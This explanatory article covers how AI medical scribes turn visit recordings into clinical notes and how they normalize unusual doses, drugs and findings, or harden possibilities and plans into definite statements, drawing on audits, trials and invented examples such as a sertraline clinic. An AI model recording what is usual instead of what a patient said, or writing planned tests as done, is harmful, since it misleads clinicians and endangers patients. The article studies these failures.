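# How AI medical scribes replace what was said with what is usual

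## From conversation to signed note, and what normalization means

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note from the conversation, so the doctor doesn't have to dictate the note as with older software. The draft appears a few minutes after the conversation, for the doctor to correct and sign. It usually reads well, but sometimes it replaces an unusual dose, symptom or remark with the ordinary one. This is normalization, and it can begin at several points between the patient speaking and the doctor signing the note.

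### From microphone to signature

In an invented example, a woman tells her doctor that she takes her blood pressure tablet, amlodipine 5 mg, every other day because a daily tablet makes her dizzy. Most people on amlodipine take it once a day. Her remark has to pass through several steps to reach the record, and any of them could change it. Kuhn (2026) points out in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that each step after the recording works only from the previous step's output, with no access to the visit itself.

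The microphone of a phone, tablet or laptop picks up the voices along with other sounds in the room. The device measures the signal thousands of times a second and turns the measurements into numbers. Some products store these numbers as a recording before sending them on, while others process them as they come in. The microphone doesn't pick up a wince or a finger pointed at the sore knee, so these are lost unless somebody describes them aloud.

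Speech recognition then produces the transcript. More than one string of words may fit the same sound, especially when people talk fast, interrupt each other or use clinical terms. The software chooses a string that fits the audio and is also probable given its training data. The probability of a string before the recording is taken into account is called the prior. If someone says "every other day" and a door slams over the word "other", the prior favours "every day".

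The software also has to work out who said what. It groups speech that seems to come from the same person and gives each group a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. When it gets this wrong, it keeps the words but attributes them to the wrong person. Kuhn's examples are a clinician's question recorded as something the patient reported, and a family history recorded as the patient's own. The task is harder when more people speak. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes consultations in which relatives routinely speak for the patient, staff interrupt, people switch languages mid-sentence, and the whole visit lasts about two minutes.

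Next, a large language model writes the note from the transcript, instructions about the format and, in some products, material already in the patient's electronic health record. It builds the text piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of what came before. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) observe in *For the record* that this step, unlike transcription, requires judgment about what is relevant and what the note can safely leave out. This is the second point where a prior comes in. Here the prior is how clinical notes usually read, and "amlodipine 5 mg daily" is typical wording.

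The format instructions are usually a template. A common one is SOAP, which stands for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment and plan. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes the system at Stanford. Doctors there record on a phone app, and Microsoft's DAX Copilot fills in four sections of the note within minutes: history of present illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. A separate section attests that the patient knew of the recording and that the clinician reviewed the text.

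Finally, the clinician edits the draft and signs it, which makes it part of the medical record and, as Kuhn notes, leaves the clinician responsible for it. The editing is often light. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a medical group in Hawaii in which clinicians rated 494 drafts. They rated 21.1% as needing no edits and 83.6% as needing changes to less than a quarter of the text. Good drafts would produce figures like these, but so would quick reading, because the clinicians who rated the drafts were also the ones who read them.

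Whether anyone can check the note later depends on how long the audio and transcript are kept. Abridge, the vendor in the Hawaii pilot, deletes both after 30 days. O'Kane and colleagues say that retention varies by product and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate, which makes sense for privacy. Kuhn adds that whatever vendors or hospitals keep may turn up in litigation. But once the recording and transcript are gone, only the invented patient's memory and her doctor's can contradict the word "daily" in her chart.

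### Why clinicians use scribes, and what they gain

Doctors took up AI scribes largely to escape paperwork. Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026) cites research from 2016 in which physicians spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients, plus another one or two hours each night, which doctors call "pajama time".

Adoption has been fast, but estimates depend on who is surveyed and what is counted. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73% of US hospitals used ambient documentation, based on a national survey that ran from April to October 2025. It was the most common of the 16 AI uses in the survey. However, a hospital can say yes when only some of its doctors use the tool, and surveys of individual physicians give much lower numbers. Doximity, an online network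 for doctors, found that 29% of the members it surveyed in winter 2025–26 used voice-based documentation tools such as scribes, up from 20% the previous spring, but it warns that they may not represent the profession. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, a wider category than scribes, up from 21% in 2024.

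Clinicians use scribes much more where an employer organizes their use. At the Cleveland Clinic, more than 4,800 clinicians have used a scribe in over 3.5 million encounters, according to a paper that clinic staff wrote with the vendor (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*). Clinicians who had used the tool at least 50 times switched it on for 70% of eligible visits.

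The time savings look real but small. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, studied clinicians at five US academic institutions. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that 21% of the 8,581 clinicians adopted a scribe, and that adoption was associated with 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record, 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation and about one extra visit every two weeks. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* gives the 13.4-minute figure per eight hours of scheduled patient time, so the saving is roughly a quarter of an hour per clinic day. Kuhn notes that primary care clinicians benefited more than specialists, and that work in the record after hours did not fall.

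Clinicians seem to feel a larger gain than the logs show. Among heavy users in Hawaii, time in notes fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment, a reduction of about 14 minutes a day. Pajama time fell by less than four minutes a day, which could be chance. Yet the number of clinicians who said they spent eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic dropped from 25 of 79 to 6. The survey covered everyone in the pilot, while the logs covered only heavy users, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the tool may reduce mental load more than it saves time.

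The evidence on burnout is more mixed. O'Kane and colleagues cite a large multi-site survey in which the share of clinicians meeting a standard definition of burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%, but they caution that most evidence in this field comes from before-and-after comparisons without control groups. In Hawaii, the share reporting burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, a change that was not statistically significant. Lukac and colleagues provide better evidence from a randomized trial of two products, DAX and Nabla. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that both improved scores on a well-being questionnaire, but only DAX reduced the measured task load. Xi (2026) adds in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that both scribes continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies.

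Notes were also 7% longer in Hawaii, and *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a study that likewise found less documentation time and longer notes. A clinician who spends less time on a longer note is signing more sentences they did not write, with fewer minutes spent on them.

### What counts as normalization

Normalization is a change that replaces what was said with something more usual or expected, so that the note reads as ordinary. Suppose the invented patient's note says "amlodipine 5 mg daily". This is normalization because the recorded version is more usual than the spoken one.

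Only some real errors clearly meet the test for normalization. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports on a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. In one history, an allergy to prawns became "nil known", which fits normalization because having no known allergy is more common. In another, a 145 mg strength became 160 mg, and we can't tell whether that was normalization without knowing how often doctors prescribe each strength of that drug. O'Kane and colleagues describe an error in the opposite direction, in which a speech recognition system changed an orthodontist's instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. That error could do harm, but it isn't normalization, because ten minutes is a much more unusual instruction than 16 hours.

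So the test requires knowing both what was said and what is usual for that drug, condition or kind of visit. A dose that is routine for one disease can be very unusual for another.

A single case shows which way the meaning moved but little about why. Random errors will sometimes produce the common value, and almost any change to a very unusual statement makes it more ordinary. Showing that scribes tend to normalize requires comparing error rates for unusual and ordinary statements. If 50 of 1,000 spoken doses are unusual, a scribe that garbles 2% of doses regardless of what they are will get 1 unusual dose and 19 ordinary ones wrong. A scribe that tends to normalize might get 5 unusual doses and the same 19 ordinary ones wrong. Its error rate would be 10% on unusual doses and 2% on the rest, but an audit that reported only totals would show 24 errors where the first scribe had 20, and most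 of the 24 would still involve ordinary doses.

Speech recognition and note generation both favour probable text, so there is reason to expect them to pull notes toward what is usual. Kuhn's narrative review lists "overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns" among the faults of note generation, but gives no count.

Omission and fabrication overlap with normalization but are distinct from it. An omission is something said in the visit that is missing from the note. Leaving out the hypothetical patient's dizziness makes her look more like everyone else on amlodipine, but leaving out her remark that the tablets are easy to swallow changes little. A fabrication, which many sources call a hallucination, is something in the note that nobody said or did. Writing "Lungs clear" when no one listened to the patient's chest makes a visit look routine, but other fabrications don't have that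 effect. Jodyn Platt's slides, published alongside John Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice* for a National Academies workshop in April 2026, reproduce an AI-written passage with an error any reader would catch. In it, a patient reports no pain when lifting her leg to get on and off a motorcycle, a kayak, a yacht, a funicular and dozens of other vehicles.

Many of a scribe's changes are welcome. If a patient says, "I take, um, two of the water pills, no, sorry, one, in the morning," the note should read "takes one diuretic tablet each morning". This drops the filler, uses the standard term and follows the patient's correction. The wording is more usual than the patient's, but the drug, the number and the time of day are what the patient meant. The test therefore applies to clinical content, not style. Even filler needs some care, because "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" can be a patient's whole answer to a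 question, and O´Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition frequently garbled or dropped them.

The rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany brought another case to the same workshop. A patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and the decision at the visit was to stop it. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus," an error that tidying up the conversation can't explain. The change fits the test because the plan at most visits is to continue a long-term drug, but a misheard word could have caused it just as easily as a model's habit of writing "continue".

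### The four error classes in scribe audits

Audits of scribes have mostly sorted errors by another principle. One example is *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), which turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the doctor read each script aloud while a commercial scribe ran, producing 44 draft notes from two products. The residents marked 127 errors, which two reviewers sorted into four classes.

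| Class | What it covers | Example from the audit | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft leaves out key information | The ear examination does not say which ear | 88 |
| Addition | The draft contains inappropriate or irrelevant added information | The patient had gone a while without flare-ups, but the note described medication use for them | 10 |
| Wrong output | The draft gives something incorrect | The note linked the wrong test with the contrast | 10 |
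| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is correct but does not suit the clinical context | The note dwelt on steroid injections that did not matter | 19 |

None of the four error classes records whether an error moved the note toward what is usual or away from it. Changing a rare dose to a common one counts as wrong output, and so does the reverse. A routine finding that nobody checked counts as an addition, and a missing unusual detail counts as an omission, like any other missing detail. Reviewers could also disagree about how to classify the amlodipine case. One would call "daily" a wrong output, while another might call it an omission because the word "other" is missing.

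*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* comes a little closer. It compares six products, and its error table has a separate row for "generalizations", where three of the six have a mark. But a vaguer statement is not always a more usual one, and a mark means only that the error occurred at least once. The totals also need careful interpretation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of sampled notes, depending on the standard they applied.

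## How an unusual dose, drug or value becomes a common one

Software that favors the usual dose makes fewer mistakes than software that relies on sound alone, so developers have a good reason to allow this bias. The mistakes that remain affect patients whose doses are unusual.

### Fifty-one patients on sertraline

Suppose a clinic has 51 patients on the antidepressant sertraline. Fifty take 50 mg a day. One is coming off the drug slowly and takes 15 mg, measured from the liquid form. Each patient says their dose once, in a room so noisy that speech recognition mixes up "fifteen" and "fifty" one time in five.

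Software that wrote down whichever number sounded closer would get about ten doses wrong (51 × 0.2 = 10.2). Nearly all of these errors would change the usual 50 mg to an unusual 15 mg, because nearly all the patients take 50 mg. A doctor who found ten or so patients on 15 mg of sertraline would soon suspect the software.

If the software also takes into account how common each dose is, it makes fewer errors, but the patient on the rare dose always gets the wrong one. Among 51 patients, 50 on 50 mg and one on 15 mg, a sound that matches "fifteen" comes from the patient on 15 mg 0.8 times on average, and from a misheard patient on 50 mg 50 × 0.2 = 10 times. The odds are therefore 12.5 to 1 that the true dose is 50 mg, so the software writes 50 mg. It also writes 50 mg when the sound matches "fifty", so every patient's chart shows 50 mg. The errors fall from about ten to one, and accuracy rises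 from 80% to 98%, but the chart of the patient on 15 mg now shows more than three times her real dose.

In this calculation, the software correctly applies Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability when evidence comes in. With a recording that poor, 50 mg is always the more likely dose. But if the software had gone by sound alone, it would have recorded the unusual patient's dose correctly four times in five, and now it never does. If she comes back every month, her chart will show 50 mg each time, and the matching entries will look like confirmation.

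A clearer recording helps, but the rarer the dose, the clearer the recording has to be. The prior favours 50 mg by 50 to 1, while a sound that matches "fifteen" favours 15 mg by only 4 to 1 (0.8 divided by 0.2). To choose 15 mg, the software would have to mix up the two words less than once in 51 times. For a dose that only one patient in 1,000 takes, it would have to mix them up less than once in 1,000 times.

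All this assumes that the prior fits the clinic's patients. A model gets its prior from training data, which may describe a very different group. If the clinic specialized in helping people come off antidepressants, and 25 of the 51 patients took 15 mg, software that kept its 50-to-1 prior would get all 25 wrong. Software that relied on sound alone would still get about ten wrong. So a prior from elsewhere can increase total errors, even though reducing them was the reason for using it.

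### How much of a transcript comes from the sound

In speech recognition, the balance between sound and prior can shift from one word to the next. The survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) describes a method that combines two sets of scores for the candidate words, one from the recognizer as acoustic evidence and one from a language model as textual evidence. The language model's scores count for more when it is confident, and the recognizer's count for more when the language model is uncertain. This is sensible on average, but a language model is likely to be confident about the number after "sertraline", so the sound would count least there, even though recognizing an unusual dose depends most on the sound.

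A speech model may get a word right while relying very little on the sound. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, replaced the stretch of audio that contained a given word and measured how much less probable the word became. They then sorted the words into five groups by the size of that drop. In the group with the smallest drop, the models still produced 76% to 83% of the words without the matching audio. In the group with the largest drop, they produced about 1%. These percentages apply only within each group, and the sorting itself guarantees a gap between the groups. Still, the experiment shows that speech models can fill in a word from its surroundings. Software could write "fifty" correctly for 50 patients in a row without once recognizing the word from the audio, and a high score on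 those 50 would not show whether it would get the next patient's number right.

Language models also change what the errors look like. Speech software has similar internal representations for words that sound alike, whereas a language model has them for words with related meanings. *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a system that predicts phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, before it predicts words. On one test set, this system got slightly more words wrong than the ordinary version, but its text was closer in sound to what the speakers had said. Its mistakes also tended to be more plausible as mishearings, especially on rare words. That might be a good trade-off for a doctor reading a note, because a garbled drug name that sounds right is easier to notice than the correctly spelled name of another drug for the same complaint.

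### How firmly a language model keeps to its prior

Even if the transcript correctly says 15 mg, the model that writes the note may still find 50 mg more likely, and what it writes depends on how much weight each side gets. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for this:

final log-odds = prior weight × prior log-odds + evidence

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds between two answers. Zero means the answers are equally likely, a positive number means the first is more likely, and a negative number means the second is. The prior log-odds are the model's log-odds before it receives the new information, and the evidence term is the amount that information adds. The prior weight sets how much the prior log-odds count, and under Bayes' rule it equals one.

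Kawada and Kellis measured the prior weight mainly with arithmetic. For example, they might give a model a message that a calculator returned 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. They first recorded how probable each model found various answers with no message, then supplied those answers one at a time and checked which ones the model adopted. In all nine models that did the arithmetic, the prior weight was between 0.20 and 0.65, which means the models kept less of their original preference than Bayes' rule prescribes. The weight was higher when the number came in a sentence from the user than when it came as the output of a tool.

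In the sertraline example, the prior log-odds for 50 mg are ln 50 = 3.912, and a sound that matches "fifteen" adds −ln 4 = −1.386. With a weight of one on the prior, the sum is 2.526, or 12.5 to 1 as before. With a weight of 0.4, it is 1.565 − 1.386 = 0.179, or about 1.2 to 1. The table gives the outcome for several weights, assuming the software always writes the more likely dose.

| Prior weight | Odds when the sound matches "fifteen" | Dose written | Errors among 51 patients |
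|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sound alone) | 4 to 1 for 15 mg | 15 mg | About 10, nearly all in patients on 50 mg |
| 0.20 | 1.8 to 1 for 15 mg | 15 mg | About 10, nearly all in patients on 50 mg |
| 0.40 | 1.2 to 1 for 50 mg | 50 mg | 1, the patient on 15 mg |
| 0.65 | 3.2 to 1 for 50 mg | 50 mg | 1, the patient on 15 mg |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 12.5 to 1 for 50 mg | 50 mg | 1, the patient on 15 mg |

At a weight of 0.4 the software still writes 50 mg for everyone, but it stops doing so at about 0.35, which is inside the range that Kawada and Kellis measured. The switching point depends on the invented numbers, and 0.4 is not an estimate of the weight in a real scribe. The models in the experiment could work out their own answers to the problems, whereas a scribe's model cannot work out a patient's dose and mainly has to carry over what the transcript contains.

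In the same experiments, a supplied answer was more persuasive when the model already found it likely. If this carries over to scribes, the note-writing model would tend to correct speech recognition errors that make a dose unusual and keep those that make it common. Suppose 50 mg is the usual dose. If speech recognition turns 15 mg into 50 mg, the wrong number matches the model's prior, so the model would tend to keep it. If speech recognition turns 50 mg into 15 mg, the prior favors 50 mg, and the model may restore the correct dose.

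The other result is more encouraging. In logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them separately. Such deference would be a serious failing when using a faulty calculator, but some of it could help a scribe, which should write down the dose a patient states even if it looks wrong.

### Answering a question and recording an answer

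An older experiment, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), used actual drug doses. Its 249 drug-dose questions came from pages on UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians, and each had an answer in milligrams. The experiment put each question to six models, first on its own and then with text from the page in which the dose had been multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10. Newer models have since replaced those six, so the results are useful mainly for their pattern.

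One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg unaided, while the real page gave 30 mg. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the real page, and to 45 mg when given a page altered to that dose. But when the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. In general, models used the supplied value less often the further it was from their own answer and the more confident they were in that answer.

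Most of the altered pages were false, and a careful reader should ignore a false page, so this doesn't demonstrate normalization. The maximum dose of olanzapine is a fact about the world, and what the model has learned about the drug is fair evidence for it. A scribe, however, has to record what one patient said she takes. If she says 300 mg, the doctor needs to see 300 mg, because either she is taking a dangerous amount or there is a misunderstanding to clear up. General knowledge about olanzapine can help the software judge whether it caught the number correctly, but it can't establish what the patient takes.

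The cases most like a scribe's are those in which the page was right and the model's own answer was wrong. In these cases, the six models kept their own answer only 2% to 4% of the time across all the subjects in the test. But drug doses were harder than some other subjects. Given the correct page, GPT-4o answered 86% of the drug questions correctly, compared with 99% of questions about people's names.

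Wu and colleagues also tested a way to reduce errors caused by false pages. It kept the model's unaided answer whenever the model's confidence in that answer was relatively higher than its confidence in the answer based on the page. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which it kept a wrong answer when the page was right also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. The trade-off is much the same as in the sertraline clinic, with fewer errors overall but more in the direction of the prior. A developer who tuned a scribe's model for general medical accuracy could make this trade-off without noticing.

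Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 used the supplied text more often when told to keep strictly to it than when told to apply reasonable judgment. Under the strict instruction, the model's confidence in its own answer made less difference. So a scribe's vendor has some control, through the wording of the prompt, over how much the model relies on the transcript rather than on what it already expects.

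A simple way to test scribes directly would be to record the same visit twice with one number changed, so that the patient says "sertraline, fifty" in one version and "sertraline, fifteen" in the other. Researchers could then compare the scribe's error rates on the two versions over many such pairs. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest is the August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues, which included 30 invented consultations containing details of the kind that scribes tend to mishandle. The auditors compared these with ten other invented consultations, not with the same consultations without those details, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of an unusual detail.

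### When a language model corrects the transcript

A language model can also alter the transcript before anyone writes a note from it. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues (2025) had six speech recognition systems transcribe 191 simulated consultations from Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, then had language models correct the transcripts. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken.

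Correction helped poor transcripts but often made good ones worse. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected transcripts of the American consultations from Microsoft's Azure speech service, the error rate fell from 14.2% to 8.5%. But when it corrected its own transcripts of the audio, the error rate rose from 6.2% to 9.8%. It also made its own British and Nigerian transcripts worse. These models are old now, but a newer model would face the same basic difficulty if it worked only from the text.

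For drugs and measurements, the gains came with new errors. Adedeji and colleagues examined the Nigerian consultations using transcripts from a weaker recognizer, NVIDIA's Canary-1B. After correction, one drug term wrongly replaced another in 44 fewer cases. However, there were 12 more drug terms that nobody had said, six more added results for vital signs and other basic measurements, and four more missing body measurements. The counts don't show whether the added drugs were common ones, so they can't establish normalization. They do suggest that a model can fix many garbled drug names and still add new drugs to the transcript.

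In one of the paper's examples, "diuretics" appears in place of "Dioralyte", a British brand of rehydration salts. Diuretics make the body lose fluid, which the salts are meant to replace. The change probably fits normalization, since a general medical term should appear far more often in training data than one country's brand name. Jaiswal and colleagues warn of the same weakness in India, where models built elsewhere may not have local trade names in their vocabulary.

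Depending on the country, between 68% and 79% of the substitutions involved a difference of fewer than five characters, and correction resolved about two-thirds of these. This is useful when the transcript contains a misspelled disease name. But "15" and "50" also differ by fewer than five characters, and replacing one with the other changes the value recorded.

Transcripts also tend to omit how clear the recording was. Suppose the patient on 15 mg speaks in a quiet room, where the software would mix up the two numbers only once in 100 times. The sound now favours 15 mg by 99 to 1, enough to outweigh the prior of 50 to 1, and the transcript correctly says 15 mg. A correcting model receives only the text, not the audio. If it treats transcribed doses as wrong one time in 20, which might be fair on average, the transcript favours 15 mg by only 19 to 1. That is too little to outweigh the prior,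 so the model replaces the correct dose.

A language model made a similar change to a nonmedical word in an experiment on disordered speech, described in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025). A recognizer correctly transcribed a sentence about a bear cub who "teased" his papa, and the language model changed the word to "asked". Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in the training data and forms of "tease" only seven times, which may explain the change. When the researchers gave the model the recognizer's confidence scores, it kept "teased". In one dataset, the model made helpful corrections to 63.8% of the low-confidence utterances and 17.5% of the high-confidence ones, so the scores were a reasonable guide to where it should intervene.

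Training can also shift the prior. In *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words with Synthetic Data*, Yamashita, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) attribute over-correction to models that rely on the text and not on how the words sounded. They used artificial voices to read out Japanese medical case reports full of rare terms. OpenAI's Whisper recognized 27.6% of the rare words correctly, and correction by a language model raised this to 29.8%. After the researchers trained the language model on artificial examples containing the rare words, the figure reached 85.0%. Adding a simplified spelling of the pronunciation raised it to 87.4%.

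The remedy can also introduce rare words that nobody said. On a set of Japanese academic talks, a version that used the International Phonetic Alphabet found many more of the rare words than Whisper alone, but about one in five of the rare words it wrote was wrong, compared with fewer than one in 200 for Whisper. A medical scribe with that fault would replace the names of some common drugs with those of rare ones.

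### Medication histories with and without video

More evidence can make a scribe rely less on what is usual. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, ten Australian pharmacists wore camera glasses while they acted out interviews about patients' medicines, with the packages in view. A scribe built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro processed 100 test interviews twice, once with video and once with sound only. It got 98% of 2,160 items right with video and 81% without.

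The gap was widest for the strength and form of each medicine, where accuracy was 97% with video and 28% without, probably because people often showed a box without reading out everything on it. A scribe strongly biased toward common values could have filled in the most common strength of each drug, but this one mostly marked the item as missing. Without video, it made 358 omissions and 52 incorrect entries. This is some evidence that a language model doesn't have to guess when information is missing, at least when the form gives it a way to report that.

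The scribe had video when it recorded the prawn allergy as "nil known" and the 145 mg strength as 160 mg. Neither error is clear evidence that it replaced an unusual value with a more common one. The study describes the allergy field as covering medication allergies, so the scribe may have left out the prawn allergy because prawns are food. The researchers suggest that closely related doses or similar-looking products may explain errors like the wrong strength, in which case the scribe may have misread a label.

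A less obvious error in the same study is a better example of normalization. One patient took a medicine to protect the stomach during treatment with prednisolone, a steroid, but the scribe recorded the reason as "heartburn", which is a more common reason to take a stomach medicine. A doctor who later read that note might renew the medicine for years instead of stopping it when the steroid treatment ended.

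The scribe got 99% of dosing directions right with video, but the study can't show how it would handle unusual treatment. The researchers chose medicines to reflect disease prevalence, so most were frequently prescribed, and they acknowledge that they did little testing of uncommon medicines or off-label uses. A bias toward usual prescriptions would have helped the scribe with nearly everything in the test.

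### Which way the audited errors went

Drug and dose errors accounted for 18.5% of the safety-related comments from clinicians in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), which doesn't separate errors that turned an unusual drug or dose into a common one from other errors. The audit by Fox and colleagues confirmed 37 of 115 suspected errors in doses and measured values, and it describes some errors in enough detail to compare what the speaker said with what the scribe wrote.

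| In the consultation | In the note | Toward the usual? |
|---|---|---|
| Cetraben, a moisturizer for dry skin | Cetirizine, an allergy tablet | Yes |
| HbA1c of about 7.7% | HbA1c of 7.0% | Unclear |
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg, up to four times a day | No |
| Ibuprofen for period pain | Nifedipine, a blood pressure drug | No |
| Temperature of 37°C | Temperature of 13.7°C | No |

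Cetraben becoming cetirizine is the best example of normalization here. The names begin alike, cetirizine is very widely used, and a patient with itchy skin might take it. Either speech recognition or the note-writing model could have made the swap. The audit can't show which, because it compared finished notes with transcripts of the consultations.

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. A value of 7.0% is a common treatment target in diabetes, so it may well have appeared more often than 7.7% in a model's training data. The software could also turn 7.7% into 7.0% by losing the second seven and filling the place with a zero. The error matters because a patient at 7.7% might need a change in treatment that may seem unnecessary at 7.0%.

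The other three errors moved away from the usual. Two paracetamol tablets at a time is an ordinary adult dose, and the clinician called it "the full dose", but the note halved it. Ibuprofen, a standard choice for period pain, became nifedipine, which is not. The third error was a temperature of 13.7°C, which no living patient can have and almost any sensible prior would have ruled out. These errors look more like those of the sound-only software in the sertraline clinic, although the halved dose could equally have come from careless summarizing. Whatever their cause, they show that the products did not reliably shift drugs and numbers toward the usual.

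Five examples can't give a rate, particularly when the auditors picked them as illustrations. The audit would probably also miss some changes like the one to Cetraben, because Fox and colleagues did not search for errors in drug terminology as a separate class, and they count standardized drug names as correct summarizing. That is right when a brand name becomes the generic name of the same drug, but a reviewer needs a reference list of drugs to tell such a change from a swap between two drugs with similar names, and the audit did not use one.

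## How doubts, plans and gaps become definite statements

A note can have every drug and number right and still mislead readers about how sure the doctor was, or whether something happened or was only discussed. In hardening, a scribe turns a possibility, a plan or an approximate figure into a definite statement. Scribes also fill gaps in the conversation with details that notes usually contain.

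### How a statement hardens

In an invented visit, a man has a hot, swollen big toe. "This might be gout," his doctor says. "I'd like to check your uric acid. For the pain we could use naproxen or colchicine. Let's go with naproxen. Actually no, you've had an ulcer, so colchicine." The scribe drafts: "Gout. Uric acid checked. Naproxen and colchicine prescribed."

Almost every medical term in the draft came from the doctor, so a search for invented drugs or diagnoses would find nothing. The draft omits only the small words around those terms. Leaving out "might" turns a suspicion into a diagnosis, and leaving out "I'd like to" turns a test the doctor wants into one already done. Without "or", two options become two prescriptions, and without "actually no", the plan still includes a drug that could give the man another ulcer.

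AI scribes sometimes record planned tests as done. Fox and colleagues found this error in 11 of their 142 consultations, and all three products made it. In one case, the clinician was going to arrange an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, if reception had a free slot. The scribe recorded the ECG as performed in clinic that day. In *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, Robeznieks describes a similar error at the Permanente Medical Group in California, where a physician mentioned scheduling a prostate exam and the scribe recorded it as done. Anyone relying on that note would see no reason to book the exam.

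In four of the audited consultations, the AI scribe recorded options as orders. One clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions. Of the 46 findings about planned tests and unchosen options, 44 were critical on the audit's severity scale, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety.

A scribe can also turn a patient's history into an order. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a cardiology clinic, describes a draft with the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer history. As with "Continue tacrolimus", the wording is standard for a plan, but here there was no plan to continue chemotherapy.

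In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then retracted the suggestion: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note read "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues couldn't fit this error into any published category of scribe error, because the clinician had mentioned the splint. Two products made the mistake, but only in this consultation, so it shows that scribes can miss a retraction, but not how often they do.

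Hardening doesn't always make a note more ordinary. In another of the audited consultations, the clinician described a warning sign of meningitis, a rash that doesn't fade under pressure. The patient's rash did fade, but the note recorded the non-fading kind as an observed finding. Changing "possible lung clot" to "lung clot" also records the less likely result, since most people tested for one don't have it. In both cases, the new statement has a form that is common in notes, but its content is less usual. Hardening is clearly normalization only when the definite version is also what one would expect for that patient or kind of visit.

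Normalization can also make a statement milder. In one audited consultation, the clinician told the patient to get in touch urgently if they suddenly gained weight. In the note, the instruction for sudden weight gain was to book a routine appointment. Most visits end with routine follow-up, so the change made the plan more ordinary but removed its urgency.

Sometimes these errors seem to come from a familiar phrase. Robeznieks reports that another Permanente doctor discussed problems with a patient's hands, feet and mouth, and the scribe's summary recorded a diagnosis of hand, foot and mouth disease, a viral infection. The three words occur together so often as the name of the disease that a model could easily fill it in.

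### How often models drop a hedge

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how well language models preserve doubt when they rewrite medical text. They collected 1,200 clinical documents and used a rule-based program to mark 9,184 phrases, each attached to a particular finding or diagnosis. The program sorted the phrases into five levels:

- definitely absent, as in "no evidence of pneumonia"
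- probable, as in "likely pneumonia"
- possible, as in "cannot exclude pneumonia"
- undetermined, as in "unclear"
- something to check, as in "rule out pneumonia"

Three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then rewrote the documents as a summary for the next clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient. They did each task once with an ordinary prompt and once with a stricter one that included the instruction "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements."

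| Task and prompt | Findings still mentioned | Of those, original level kept | Of those, made definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician summary, ordinary | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Clinician summary, stricter | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, ordinary | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, stricter | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models kept the original level for about 34% to 46% of the findings they mentioned. The stricter prompt raised this by 7 to 19 percentage points, to at most 62.5%. Part of the gain may have come from other instructions in that prompt, such as to add no new facts and to keep the original level of detail.

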